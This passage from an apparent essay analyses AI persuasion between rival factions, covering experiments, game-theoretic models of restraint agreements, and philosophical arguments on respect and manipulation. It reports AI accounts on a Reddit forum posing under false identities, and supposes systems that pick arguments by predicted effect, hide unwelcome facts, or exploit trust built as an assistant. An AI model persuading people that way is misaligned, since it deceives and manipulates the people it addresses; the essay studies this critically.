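This is weaker evidence than it seems, because polls record opinions after any persuasion has happened. If AI ads won voters over in September, the October polls would already have counted those voters, and the ads would cause no polling error. Only persuasion in the last days of the campaign would show up as a miss, and other errors could easily hide it. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average, and attributed most of the miss to wrong guesses about who would vote. Morris's own last poll was about right on how many voters were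 switching parties. The polls are evidence against a huge last-minute swing caused by AI, but they can't rule out a shift of a point or two, or an earlier shift. They also can't show how the Republicans would have done without the ads.

Foreign influence operations have also achieved little. OpenAI's first report on them, in 2024, covered five that used its models, and Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But that report is two years old, and OpenAI can only report the operations it catches.

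One case outside the laboratory points the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. According to Linch, the AI was more persuasive than about 98 percent of real users. The accounts also claimed false identities, including that of a rape victim. The people they persuaded hadn't agreed to take part in a study, but they had come to the forum to hear counterarguments.

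Linch places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in general. Linch's definition of persuasion goes well beyond debate to include building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. If this estimate is right, AI could still be the best persuader in the world in a short text conversation with a willing stranger. But it would not be superhuman at persuasion, which means persuading people far better than the best human persuaders do across many real settings.

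### Why the laboratory and the world differ

The main difference between experiments and real campaigns is attention. Participants in experiments are paid to read what the AI writes, while voters can delete a text. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and getting someone's attention the hard part. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

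Trust may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. Tadepalli argues that participants treat the AI as a trusted source by default. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes research in which voters were significantly more distrustful of videos with an AI disclaimer. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive.

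Most of these experiments present only one side's case, whereas people in an election also hear from the other side. People who volunteer to discuss a policy also may not feel strongly about it. The strength of people's views could help explain why Lin and colleagues found a much smaller effect in the United States, where most people presumably already had firm views of Donald Trump. Initial opposition alone was not much of a barrier in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. There, 48 percent of people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human persuaders.

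A and B shouldn't rely on these obstacles. If many of A's members already used an assistant that B controlled, B wouldn't have to compete for their attention or earn their trust. Hackenburg and colleagues warn of a similar risk, that the companies building the most persuasive systems could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding what those systems argue for. A secret breach would also face no competing campaign, so in that respect the experiments are a better guide to it than the midterms are.

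### Opinions and values

All of this evidence concerns opinions, votes or small donations, whereas A and B are worried about their values. People can change their opinions without changing their values. Suppose B's system tells one of A's members that birth control for deer would stop overgrazing and let a forest recover. She now supports the program, but only because she still wants the forest to be as wild as possible. Her values would have changed if she had come to think that the suffering of deer was a reason to intervene even when intervening made the forest less wild.

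None of these experiments measured that second kind of change. Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis covered attitudes, intentions and compliance. Linch notes that studies before 2026 typically measured stated beliefs, not long-run preferences. The closest work may be a 2026 paper by Landes, Francis and Everett on AI moral advice, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite as evidence that AI can change people's moral stances. But someone can change their moral stance for the same reason that A's member changed her mind about the deer.

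A better test would ask people to make trade-offs between the things they care about, with the facts held fixed. After people had talked with the AI many times over several months, the researchers would ask them about cases it had never mentioned. If A's member had really come to care about wild animals' suffering, her answers about parasites and forest fires should change too, and the change should last at least a year.

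It is hard to guess what such a test would find. AI's advantage seems to come from supplying facts quickly, and facts may do less to change what someone cares about. The measured effects also fade quickly, which suggests that most people drift back to their earlier views. But people often acquire their values slowly, from those they spend time with, and an AI companion could spend more time with someone than any friend does. An experiment with a 14-minute conversation can't tell us much about such slow influence. A and B would be negotiating over a power that nobody has yet shown to exist, but they would be unwise to wait for proof if they would get it only by losing members.

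### Limits on reach and volume

The clauses in the previous section mostly govern what an AI may write and how a faction produces it. A campaign's total effect depends on how many people it reaches, how many of them engage, how far each conversation moves them and how much of the change lasts. Rules about content mainly affect how far each conversation moves people, and the other factors may make a bigger difference. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment, slowing the AI to human speed cut its effect by 4.2 points, or roughly a third. By comparison, contacting a tenth as many people would cut a campaign's total effect by about nine tenths.

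A and B could therefore limit how many of each other's members their systems may approach and how much each system may write to any one person about the disputed questions. The factions could agree on both limits without agreeing on what manipulation is.

A speed limit alone would be easy to get around. The slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and B could run a million copies of it at once. The experiments also stopped each conversation after ten turns. Without that cap, a slow AI could continue for weeks and eventually make as many claims as a fast one. A yearly word limit per person would prevent this, but it would have to allow for a member of A who sincerely wants to hear B's case at length. The factions could exempt conversations that the member started, but they would then again have to decide what counts as an invitation.

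## When both sides gain from restraint

Rival groups will accept limits on AI persuasion only if each expects to do better under them than in an open contest. Brian Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a reason to think rivals can often do better by compromising. In his example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists are racing to build the first AI with general human abilities, and the winner can impose its values on the whole future. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning. Each values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each side.

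Suppose they make a deal instead. The welfarists get to remove about 60 percent of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't need. They also keep some of every species and add lifelike robot animals that don't suffer. If each side rates this guaranteed outcome at 60, both prefer it to the race.

The extra 10 exists because the two sides care most about different things. A restraint agreement offers a separate gain, which comes from not fighting. If A and B stop their AI campaigns, they save the resources those campaigns would have used. They still have to decide what happens to the insects, but both are still around to bargain over it later.

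That saving could be large if campaigns to change values mostly cancel out. *Against moral advocacy* (Christiano, 2013) discusses attempts to make people care more about animals, God or their ancestors, in the hope that the change will last and eventually affect how society uses its resources. Christiano finds such lasting change far-fetched, but mainly objects that it would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (Baumann) summarizes the argument that spreading values is often a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is another's loss. If one group spreads its values, others will spread opposing ones, and nothing changes on balance. The groups are then collectively worse off because they have spent money on their campaigns.

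Baumann only partly agrees, because values are rarely exact opposites (nobody wants to minimize total welfare) and advocacy can help people reflect. Baumann distinguishes two kinds of advocacy. The first gives people arguments for both sides, which helps them reach the view they would hold on reflection. The second merely promotes a view, and only this kind is a problem for cooperation. How much A and B would gain from restraint therefore depends on how much of their campaigning is mere promotion. The extreme case, in which all of it is, is the easiest to start with.

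### A contest for influence

Economists often use a model called the Tullock contest for cases like this. Applying it to A and B is only illustrative. The two factions compete for influence worth 100, and each side's share equals its spending divided by total spending. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A ends up with

100 × *a* / (*a* + *b*) − *a*.

A will keep spending until one more unit of money wins influence worth only one unit, which happens when 100 × *b* / (*a* + *b*)² = 1. B reasons the same way, and both conditions hold only when each side spends 25. Each then has influence worth 50 and nets 25. Neither can net more by changing only its own spending. If B spends 25, A nets 24.4 by spending 20 and 24.5 by spending 30.

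Under restraint neither side spends anything. If influence stays evenly divided, each nets 50, twice as much as before.

But each side is tempted to cheat, because when B spends nothing, even a tiny campaign by A wins the whole 100. If they played only once, both would cheat. They can do better if they play repeatedly and any breach ends the agreement for good, returning both to spending 25. A then gains an extra 50 once by cheating but loses 25 in every later round. If A gives the next round a weight of *d* relative to the present one, the round after that *d*², and so on, all later rounds together have a weight of *d* / (1 − *d*). A will keep its promise if 25 × *d* / (1 − *d*) is at least 50, which means *d* must be at least 2/3.

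Slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain, because a round lasts as long as it takes to discover a breach and respond to it. Most organizations care about next month at least two thirds as much as this month, but they may not care that much about the next decade.

This reasoning fails if a single campaign can convert the other side permanently. If A breaks the agreement and wins over all of B's members for good, nobody is left to retaliate, and A gets 100 in this round and every later one, compared with 50 a round for keeping its promise. Caring more about the future doesn't give A a reason to keep the agreement, because a patient faction puts more value on the later rounds of complete control.

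Even a modest chance of permanent conversion can wreck the agreement. Suppose a surprise campaign has a one-in-three chance of winning for good and otherwise leads back to the open contest. The cheater can then expect an average of 50 in each later round, the same as if it had kept its promise, and it also gains an extra 50 in the first round. At a chance of one in three or more, no amount of patience is enough to sustain restraint. At 10 percent, restraint is still possible, but each side has to value the next round at least 0.74 times as much as the current one.

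Tomasik compares the race to build the first general AI to a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which each side does better by defecting although both would prefer that neither did. Most competition, by contrast, is repeated. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated dilemmas, the successful strategies cooperated at first and answered defection with defection. Tomasik adds that even the AI race has many intermediate steps at which the parties can cooperate or defect. A and B could therefore agree to limits that apply month by month, so that a breach wins only a few members before the other side can respond.

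A deposit could also replace retaliation, but it would have to be very large. If A weights the next round at 0.9, a permanent victory is worth an extra 500 to it, ten times what it nets per round under the agreement. A would have to risk a deposit of more than 500, held by someone outside both factions.

### Unequal persuaders and side payments

Now suppose each unit A spends on persuasion has the effect of three units spent by B. Each side spends 18.75. A wins three quarters of the influence and nets 56.25, while B nets 6.25. A would therefore refuse an even split, worth 50, without a side payment of at least 6.25. B would gain 43.75 from an even split, so it could pay up to that amount.

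| A's effectiveness compared with B's | Each side spends | A nets | B nets | Least A would accept for an even split | Most B could pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 25 | 25 | 25 | Nothing | 25 |
| 2 times | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 | Nothing | 38.9 |
| 3 times | 18.75 | 56.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 43.75 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 82.6 | 0.8 | 32.6 | 49.2 |

A still accepts an even split when it has a moderate advantage, and asks for money only when its persuasion is about 2.4 times as effective as B's. But the total saving from restraint shrinks as the gap widens, from 50 between equals to about 17 when A is ten times as effective, because a much stronger faction can win without spending much.

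A payment of exactly 6.25 would leave A no better off than in the open contest. A might sign the agreement, but it wouldn't comply, because it would lose nothing if B went back to the contest. If B pays at the end of each round in which both sides have complied, a payment of about 18 makes the agreement easiest to sustain. Both sides will then keep it if they give the next round a weight of at least about 0.73. A much larger payment would leave B too little to lose by cheating.

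If the two sides instead divided the gain from restraint evenly, B would give A 25, leaving A with 75 and B with 25, the same shares of influence they would have won in the contest. This result fits Tomasik's view that a compromise will reflect each side's chance of winning. Tomasik concedes that this conflicts with ordinary ideas of fairness, but sees no way to avoid it.

It also gives A a reason to build a better persuader just to bargain with it. As Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out, the outcome of any bargain depends on how power is distributed and on what would happen without a deal. If A raises its effectiveness from equal to three times B's, an even division of the gain leaves it with 75 instead of 50, although it never uses the system. B has the same incentive, and the two could spend on building AI persuaders whatever they save by not using them. (Whether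 A would be extorting B is a moral question that the arithmetic doesn't settle.)

Cash may be the wrong payment for restraint. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value, one they refuse to weigh against ordinary goods, seems to make them less willing to compromise. They are more willing to trade one sacred value for another. A might be insulted if B offered it money not to convert B's members, but might accept B's promise never to interfere with a particular rainforest.

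A payment would also embarrass B. Tomasik suggests that opposed charities may rarely agree to cancel out their donations partly because the less effective side doesn't want to admit its weakness by accepting a ratio other than one to one. B's leaders would have to explain to their own members why B was paying A and not the other way around.

### What the model leaves out

Treating all campaigning as waste exaggerates the gain from restraint. Tomasik describes an activist who tries to convince supporters of the death penalty that it is wrong. If she uses evidence and clear reasoning, she leaves people better informed, and many will be glad of it. Deceptive images and ominous music do not inform them. Two groups that argue honestly may convert equal numbers of people, so that neither gains on the other, and still benefit everyone. A and B would lose that benefit under the silence clause but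 not under the truth clause.

The model also assumes that influence is evenly divided when nobody campaigns. Suppose instead that A has 80 percent of it and B has 20. If their AI systems are equally effective, B would net 25 in an open contest and only 20 under restraint. B should therefore refuse any agreement that preserves this division, and small factions with good technology will often be in this position. The result would be different if existing influence gave a group an advantage in the contest, as it probably does.

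Real factions may also value their first bit of influence much more than their last. Baumann argues that a little concern for suffering might achieve a lot, because societies already stun animals before slaughter and pass basic welfare laws even though most people care little about farm animals. A faction that could get most of what it wants from a modest share of influence should prefer a guaranteed quarter to a gamble on all of it.

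Some factions would rather gamble than compromise. Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this agent, half the universe's matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so a 50 percent chance of everything is twice as good as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

Forethought describes a more ordinary obstacle to compromise. If two views value each extra unit of resources as much as the last, they have little to gain from a deal unless the same resources can serve both. People who worship two different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, even though the worshippers' views look more alike. A and B both care intensely about the same forests, so they may resemble the worshippers. This would mainly reduce their gains from a later compromise over the insects,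 and they could still save the cost of their campaigns.

Finally, the model includes only what the factions win and spend, not how individuals are treated. A member of B who joins A's side after months of manipulation has reason to complain even if the totals are favorable.

### Who would refuse

A faction has good reason to refuse an even split if it is a much stronger persuader, or if it only thinks it is. Suppose A and B are equally effective, but each believes it is three times as effective as the other. Each expects to net 56.25 in a contest, so both refuse the even split, which would have given them 50 each. They then spend 18.75 apiece, split the influence equally and net 31.25. A side payment can't make the even split acceptable to both, because each thinks the other should pay.

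Tomasik lists overconfidence as one possible reason opposed groups seldom cancel their efforts, and adds that rivals may have incentives to deceive each other about their strength. A and B could reduce the problem by testing both systems on volunteers who belong to neither faction. Neither side would want to do badly on purpose, because a poor result would weaken its claim to a payment.

A faction that is sure it is right may object to treating persuasion as a contest. It may argue that persuasion is how people find out what is true, and that a truce would protect its rival's mistakes. This is a good reason to keep methods that work better for a true view than for a false one, such as a valid proof or a careful experiment, but not methods that work for whoever uses them, such as flattery or a frightening soundtrack. If A has the better arguments, banning flattery should help A, because more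 will then depend on the arguments. A faction confident in its case therefore has reason to reject the silence clause and welcome the truth clause.

Experiments by Costello and Hackenburg and their colleagues suggest that AI persuasion does not favor the truth very strongly unless someone makes it do so. There is even less reason to think that the better persuader will have better values. Forethought warns that some ideas might be so catchy that people are likely to adopt them just from considering them, whether or not the ideas are right. Outside pressure can also change values. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. They may well be right, but the government's power was not evidence of that. Similarly, if A's system converted nine tenths of B's members, A would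 probably conclude that the truth had won, but B would have concluded the same if its system had been stronger.

A faction that finds its rival's values monstrous is harder to answer. Tomasik discusses a farmer called Joe who thinks that Black Americans should be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Tomasik accepts that persuading Joe, even with purely intellectual arguments, technically harms him. But Joe's side has so little power that any compromise would be more than 99 percent against slavery, or his opponents could offer him a couple of shirts for permission to persuade him. Few of Joe's opponents would agree to leave slaveholders alone in return for being left alone themselves.

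The contest model can represent this attitude. Suppose A and B are equally effective, but A considers each unit of B's influence twice as bad as a unit of its own is good. Moving one unit from B to A then matters three times as much to A as before. A spends 56.25, B spends 18.75, and A wins three quarters of the influence. A prefers this to an even split, even though it spends more than twice what it would against an ordinary rival. B could still pay A to hold back, since A would need at least 18.75 and B could pay up to 43.75, but a faction that thinks B's values are monstrous is also the least likely to accept B's money.

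If both sides feel this way, each spends 75, so restraint saves each of them 75 instead of 25. Two equally strong factions that hate each other therefore have more to gain from a truce than two that merely disagree, though their leaders may find it much harder to propose one.

### A third faction

With a third equally strong faction, C, each faction spends 22.2 in an open contest and nets 11.1. If all three hold back, each nets 33.3. But cheating becomes more tempting, because each faction has a smaller share to lose and can still win the whole 100. For restraint to last, the weight each faction puts on the next round now has to be at least 3/4. For *n* equal factions it has to be at least *n* / (*n* + 1), so ten factions would need a weight of about 0.91.

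C might also refuse to sign. If A and B stopped all their AI campaigns, C could win everything with very little spending, so their agreement would have to let them respond to C. Suppose A and B stop competing with each other, run a joint campaign against C and split the result. The alliance and C each spend 25 and net 25. A and B then get 12.5 each, up from 11.1, while C's net gain rises from 11.1 to 25. Most of the benefit goes to C, so each faction would rather stay out and let the other two sign.

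One remedy is an agreement that takes effect only when every major faction has joined, as some international treaties do. But new factions can form later. Some of A's members might dislike the truce and break away to continue the campaign, and B would have trouble telling a real split from a staged one. If A keeps a system for use against C, it could also use that system against B.

### Signing before anyone knows who is stronger

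Christiano outlines an agreement against manipulation and gives a reason to reach one early. In the example, Alice and Bob talk at a pace that suits them while the competition around them speeds up. Before they can agree on anything, it becomes clear that one of them is far more powerful. Both would have preferred to promise early on to treat each other with respect, when neither knew who would be more powerful, but they lose that chance once they know.

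For example, suppose that either A or B will soon be three times as effective as the other, and each has an even chance of being the stronger one. Each would get an average of 31.25 from an open contest, compared with 50 from an even split, so both should sign without any payment. If they wait until A turns out to be stronger, A will want a payment of at least 6.25 to sign.

But signing early doesn't remove A's temptation to leave later. Once A learns it is stronger, it will prefer the contest, worth 56.25, to the even split it agreed to. To give the eventual leader a reason to stay, the factions could agree in advance that whichever side falls behind will pay the other about 18 a round. When they sign, each is as likely to receive this payment as to make it, so it costs neither of them anything on average.

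A faction that expects to grow may still prefer to wait. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could become much larger, and so would not settle early for small concessions. Tomasik compares this to a startup deciding whether to sell. Startups also take a risk by waiting. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was lower than that.

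Private knowledge also makes agreement harder. If B's engineers know that their system has fallen behind, B will be eager to sign, and A may hold out because of that eagerness. Agreement is easiest while neither side has such secrets, which probably means before either has built a very strong system.

At that stage, though, neither side knows exactly what to ban, because it can't yet tell which methods would change people's deepest values. Christiano suggests that parties in a hurry could make a minimal agreement, such as staying ignorant of who is winning until they have worked out better terms, though he admits the idea is rather weird. A and B would find this especially difficult because they would notice if their members were leaving. A more practical agreement would specify the size of the payment, who decides whether one system is stronger, and how the parties can revise the rules.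 It would leave the list of forbidden methods for later.

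## Whether respect forbids powerful AI persuasion

A faction might decide that it has no right to use a very powerful persuader on its rivals, whatever the bargain on offer. Christiano describes the proposed promise as one to treat each other with respect, but does not spell out why respect would require it. An argument can be put together from familiar ideas in moral philosophy:

1. People deserve respect as agents who govern themselves by their own judgment.
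2. Influence that people cannot assess defeats their judgment.
3. Sufficiently powerful AI persuasion is influence that people cannot assess.
4. So respect forbids sufficiently powerful AI persuasion.

If this argument is sound, A and B have a reason to hold back regardless of whose system is stronger. But all three premises need qualifying, especially the third.

### Kant and respect for judgment

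The first premise comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. He also held that when others are mistaken, respect requires us to suppose that their judgment contains some truth and to look for it, rather than dismiss their mistakes as absurd.

In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall finds two kinds of respect in the Kantian tradition. Rationality respect means treating people as fellow reasoners, including by giving them reasons, pointing out their errors and being open to learning from them. Agency respect means not interfering with what people are trying to do, even when they are being foolish. Someone who spends every weekend watching kitten videos may be neglecting a duty to improve themselves, but nobody else is entitled to switch the videos off for that reason.

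Rationality respect and agency respect can conflict. Suppose Nora, a member of A, believes in leaving nature alone partly because all her friends do. Rationality respect suggests that B should tell her why it thinks she is wrong, but agency respect suggests that B should be careful, because the belief also helps her keep her friends.

Not everyone accepts Kant's premise. If B's members judge actions only by their results, they may see respect as a useful habit that they should set aside when enough animals are suffering. Even philosophers who accept the premise rarely treat it as absolute. Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical FBI interrogator who could manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden, and manipulation seems justified in that case. B could say its position is similar, since it believes A's members are helping to prolong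 suffering on a huge scale.

Marshall offers a case closer to B's. Your cousin, a white supremacist and an aggressive driver, is about to drive 200 miles to a white supremacist convention. He invites you to try to stop him, and the only nonviolent way to do it is to hide his keys. Marshall doubts that hiding them is clearly justified, and thinks you might owe your cousin an apology even if it is. Marshall also thinks that most political beliefs do no more direct harm than the cousin's trip, because they do harm mainly through votes, and that there is a strong presumption against interfering with how people vote.

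B may reply that the cousin's analogy greatly understates the danger to wild animals. But A thinks remaking ecosystems would be a catastrophe, so it could claim the same exemption, and then the duty would protect nobody.

### Buss on manipulation and choice

The philosopher Sarah Buss (2005) rejects the idea behind the second premise. She argues that the duty not to manipulate people has little to do with autonomy, or self-government. Manipulators usually depend on their victims' choices rather than taking them away, and a self-governing person would not always refuse to be manipulated. For example, people who are courting pretend to be indifferent and choose their music carefully, and romance might be poorer without such manipulation.

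Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, restate the argument in three steps. People act autonomously if they make the choice they see as justified in the circumstances. Deception does not prevent them from doing that. So deception does not undermine autonomy, and whatever is wrong with it must be something else.

Martin and Strudler reject the first step. Their example is Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, in which Johannes wins Cordelia's love by lying about his feelings and plans, then abandons her. Cordelia thought her choice was justified, but she was wrong about who Johannes was. They conclude that the deeper the factual error behind a choice, the less autonomous the choice is, unless the error is the chooser's own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. Columbus was wrong about what lay across the Atlantic but knew he was gambling, whereas Cordelia trusted Johannes to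 tell her the truth, which gave him control over her decision.

This is a good reply when an AI system lies to A's members, or spends a year earning their trust as an assistant and then uses that trust on B's behalf. It is less helpful when a system changes people's values without causing any factual error. Martin and Strudler also discuss a case like this. You love dogs, but your spouse, a neuroscientist who hates them, secretly implants desires that make you wholeheartedly give your schnauzer to the pound. If you found out, the new desires would seem alien, but you would have no other values from which to reject them. Martin and Strudler think it is unclear what you should do.

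A's converts could be in the same position. If B's system made Nora care about the suffering of wild animals, she would probably approve of the change afterward. Her approval would not show whether B had respected her, because the schnauzer's owner might approve as well, and people who change their minds for good reasons are also glad that they did.

Buss has her own account of when manipulation is wrong. In a phrase Marshall quotes, the bad seducer treats the other person as "a character in his plot" and not as someone who shares his world. This account could replace the second premise of the argument from respect. B would then wrong Nora by planning her change of mind while she had no comparable influence over B. That describes a large AI campaign rather well, since B's system may have learned from millions of conversations and Nora has only her side of one. But if the inequality makes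 this wrong, Nora's complaint would be weaker once she had an equally good system working for her.

### Strength is not the same as opacity

The third premise is mistaken because how far an influence moves people doesn't determine whether they can judge it. A proof that there is no largest prime number convinces nearly everyone who follows it, and they can check every line. A rumor may be impossible to check even if it convinces hardly anyone.

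Current evidence only partly supports the premise that powerful AI persuasion defeats people's judgment. At full speed, the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made a checkable claim about every 23 seconds, which is faster than anyone can verify claims. But most of its persuasive effect faded, so if it did defeat people's judgment, it usually did so only temporarily.

More time would help with the problem of speed. B could put its claims in writing, with sources, and Nora could ask her own AI to check them. Helping her is harder when both sides have good points. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that very fast and complex change might leave people unable to judge between conflicting AI advice, even if much of it is accurate and reasonable. *Toxic online environments are what makes rational persuasion...* (2024), a reply to work on wrongful rational persuasion, describes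 how someone who cannot weigh two sets of reasons about healthy eating may side with whichever they heard first. If A's members were in that position, B could win just by reaching them first, even if everything it told them was true.

But people often rely on claims they can't assess without being disrespected, as when a patient takes a doctor's word about a drug. A good doctor's advice, however, depends on whether the drug works, while a system trained to convert A's members will use whatever converts them. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that manipulators are interested in reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can suit them as well as a good one.

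This suggests a better third premise, based on how a system chooses what to tell people rather than how powerful it is: respect forbids AI persuasion that uses whatever moves the listener, whether or not it is a good reason. Much powerful AI persuasion would probably work this way, but some might not.

### When giving reasons is disrespectful

Giving someone honest reasons can also be insulting. Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of their agency, conveys that distrust and intrudes on a decision that is theirs to make. Suppose a friend has a month to choose between two jobs, and on the first day you send her ten pages in favor of one. Every page may be sensible, but you have implied that she could not have worked it out herself.

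Tsai's critics disagree about what can make rational persuasion wrong. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts that it can be disrespectful, but argues that the wrong lies in going against the person's will. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is so in the special sense of interfering with someone's inquiry in order to improve their beliefs.

None of this fits B very well. Unlike your friend's job, which is her own business, the fate of wild animals isn't only Nora's concern, and B campaigns for the animals' sake, not hers. Tsai's worry would apply if B kept sending Nora arguments because it doubted that she could think for herself. The point about her will applies more widely, since B could go against her will simply by writing to her after she asked it to stop.

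Marshall goes further than Tsai about political beliefs. People often keep these beliefs for personal reasons, such as staying close to their friends, while taking pride in having reasoned their way to them. A persuader is insensitive if they ignore the personal reasons, rude if they point them out, and manipulative if they quietly work around them.

Marshall's main example of working around them is a canvassing method that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested. Canvassers listen without judging, encourage voters to reflect on personal stories, and avoid direct argument. Conversations of about ten minutes shifted attitudes toward transgender people and undocumented immigrants by several percentage points for several months. Marshall considers the method manipulative on its face, because the canvassers falsely appear open-minded and don't mention that they have trained in a psychological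 technique.

An AI system could do the same with millions of people and never lose patience. But Marshall's argument applies equally to a neighbor at the door, so it can't explain why A and B should restrict only AI. It also establishes only a presumption against persuasion. Marshall favors persuasion on the whole and thinks the good it does can outweigh the disrespect.

### The case for arguing with people

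On an older view, we show people respect by arguing with them. Cholbi (2016) notes that John Stuart Mill ruled out compulsion and control as ways to change someone's behavior, but allowed reasoning, persuading and entreating. If B believes that Nora is making a terrible mistake, not trying to persuade her might seem condescending or indifferent.

Galley (2026) develops the charge of condescension in *The Ethics of Persuasion*. In Galley's example, David, a professor on his way to lecture on vaccine misinformation, talks to Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has arguments ready but decides she is beyond reason and keeps quiet. Galley thinks David treats Rebecca as a thing to be managed, when he should see her as someone who has made an error and could correct it. On this view, there is a presumption against giving up on people because we distrust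 their ability to engage with moral reasons.

B has a better excuse than David for holding back. It would withhold its AI system because nobody, including its own members, could reliably judge what such a system told them, so B would not be treating A as inferior. David was about to offer the same arguments to a roomful of other people, so his silence was a judgment about Rebecca in particular. B can also satisfy Galley by continuing to argue in ordinary ways.

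The charge of indifference is harder to answer. Suppose B's volunteers would need 50 years to convince people whom AI could convince in one. Restraint would then delay help for wild animals by 49 years. That delay would harm the animals, but B would not disrespect A's members by waiting. The harm is a reason to think that other considerations might sometimes outweigh respect for persons, but it doesn't show that respect requires the AI campaign.

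### True reasons that almost nobody resists

Suppose B's system talks to 1,000 of A's members for an hour each. Everything it tells them is true and relevant, and 950 of them come to believe that people should intervene in nature. Four features might suggest that B has wronged them: the success rate, the listeners' inability to answer, how the system chose its arguments, and the lack of consent.

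A high success rate alone can't make persuasion wrong. The proof about prime numbers convinces nearly everyone too, and a swindler who fools only 50 people in 1,000 still wrongs all 50. The philosopher Robert Nozick did object to using arguments to force people to believe things. According to Reason's *Explaining Nozick* (1982), he declined to argue directly for his own positions because he considered that "coercive philosophy". He joked elsewhere about an argument so powerful that anyone who refused to accept it would die. But people who accept a proof because they see that it is sound have used their judgment, even if they couldn't really have rejected it.

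A very high success rate is still a warning sign. B could investigate it by having the system argue for leaving nature alone to 1,000 volunteers who favor intervention, again using only true and relevant reasons. If 950 of them also converted, the system's success would seem to depend on its skill and not on which view was better supported. If only 100 did, the reasons themselves would probably explain much of the original success, though one view could just be catchier. Marshall raises a similar doubt about canvassing with stories, which seems as if it would work equally well for conservative causes.

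Now suppose the success rate stays at 95 percent but listeners can answer back. Each gets a transcript, a month to think and their own AI to search for objections. If 950 still convert, they have much less to complain about. Galley describes persuaders who want their listeners to appreciate the reasons but leave them no room to argue, and sees this as a failure to return respect. Having room to reply matters here, whether or not the listener has a good reply. A student who can't find a flaw in a sound proof has no grievance against the teacher, but a listener does have one if they would have found the flaw in a claim had the next claim not arrived 23 seconds later.

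Rationality respect also requires persuaders to be open to learning something. A system that B has trained only to convert people can't meet that standard on its own, but B could have it report the best objections people raise, and B's leaders could take them seriously.

The choice of arguments is more troubling. Suppose two systems send Nora the same ten true reasons, one because they bear most directly on the question and the other because it predicted that they would move her. But if a relevant fact would put her off, such as the risk that treating a lake for parasites will wipe out its fish, the first system would include it and the second would leave it out. Thomas Mitchell argues that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead an audience even if the communicator uses only rational persuasion. Nora would probably mistake the second system's ten reasons for a fair sample of what B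 knows.

Tailoring is not always bad for Nora. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) argues that personal autonomy requires people to act for reasons that fit their commitments and life plans. A search for whatever persuades might find reasons that fit Nora's commitments unusually well. But it might also exploit a quirk, as with the story of the dying fawn, and B can't tell which it has done from the number of converts alone.

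Choosing arguments by their predicted effect therefore comes closest to being wrong on its own. B could correct much of the problem by requiring its system to include the strongest reasons against B's view. That would probably lower the system's success rate, and the size of the drop would roughly measure how much the system had gained by leaving those reasons out.

Finally, B could ask permission. Suppose it tells Nora that 950 of the last 1,000 people to have this conversation changed their minds and explains how the system picks its arguments, and she still wants to go ahead. Marshall thinks that fully informed and rational consent can remove the disrespect entirely. Two people with the same training in persuasion could even agree to use any trick they liked on each other.

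Lack of consent seems to matter less when nothing else is wrong. One honest letter that Nora didn't ask for is a small imposition, like a leaflet through the door. Lack of consent matters much more when the persuader is hiding something, because only her consent could have made the method acceptable, and she never had the chance to give or refuse it.

### Consent and membership

It is hard to give proper consent to a change in one's values. Marshall imagines a man who believes the Moon landing was a hoax and invites passersby at a public booth to change his mind. A skilled persuader takes apart his whole view of the world, ignoring signs that this is devastating him. The man agreed to an argument without knowing what he stood to lose. Similarly, Nora might expect an interesting hour about parasites and end up estranged from her friends.

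B could make her consent more meaningful by telling her about such risks and letting her stop at any time. It should also ask for her consent again after a week away from the system, because a very persuasive AI could presumably persuade her to continue.

Consent belongs to each person, which limits what the factions' leaders can sign. A's leaders can't give B permission to manipulate Nora, because the protection is hers. It is less clear whether they may arrange for her not to hear from B at all.

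B does not wrong Nora merely by leaving her alone, because nobody has a duty to seek her out and argue with her. But A's leaders asked B to do so, and their reasons matter. If they wanted to protect her from a system that no one can judge, she may be grateful. If they were afraid that she would find B's arguments convincing, they are treating her much as David treated Rebecca. Two shops that agree not to advertise to each other's customers raise a similar problem. Either shop is free not to advertise, but the agreement deprives customers of offers they might have wanted.

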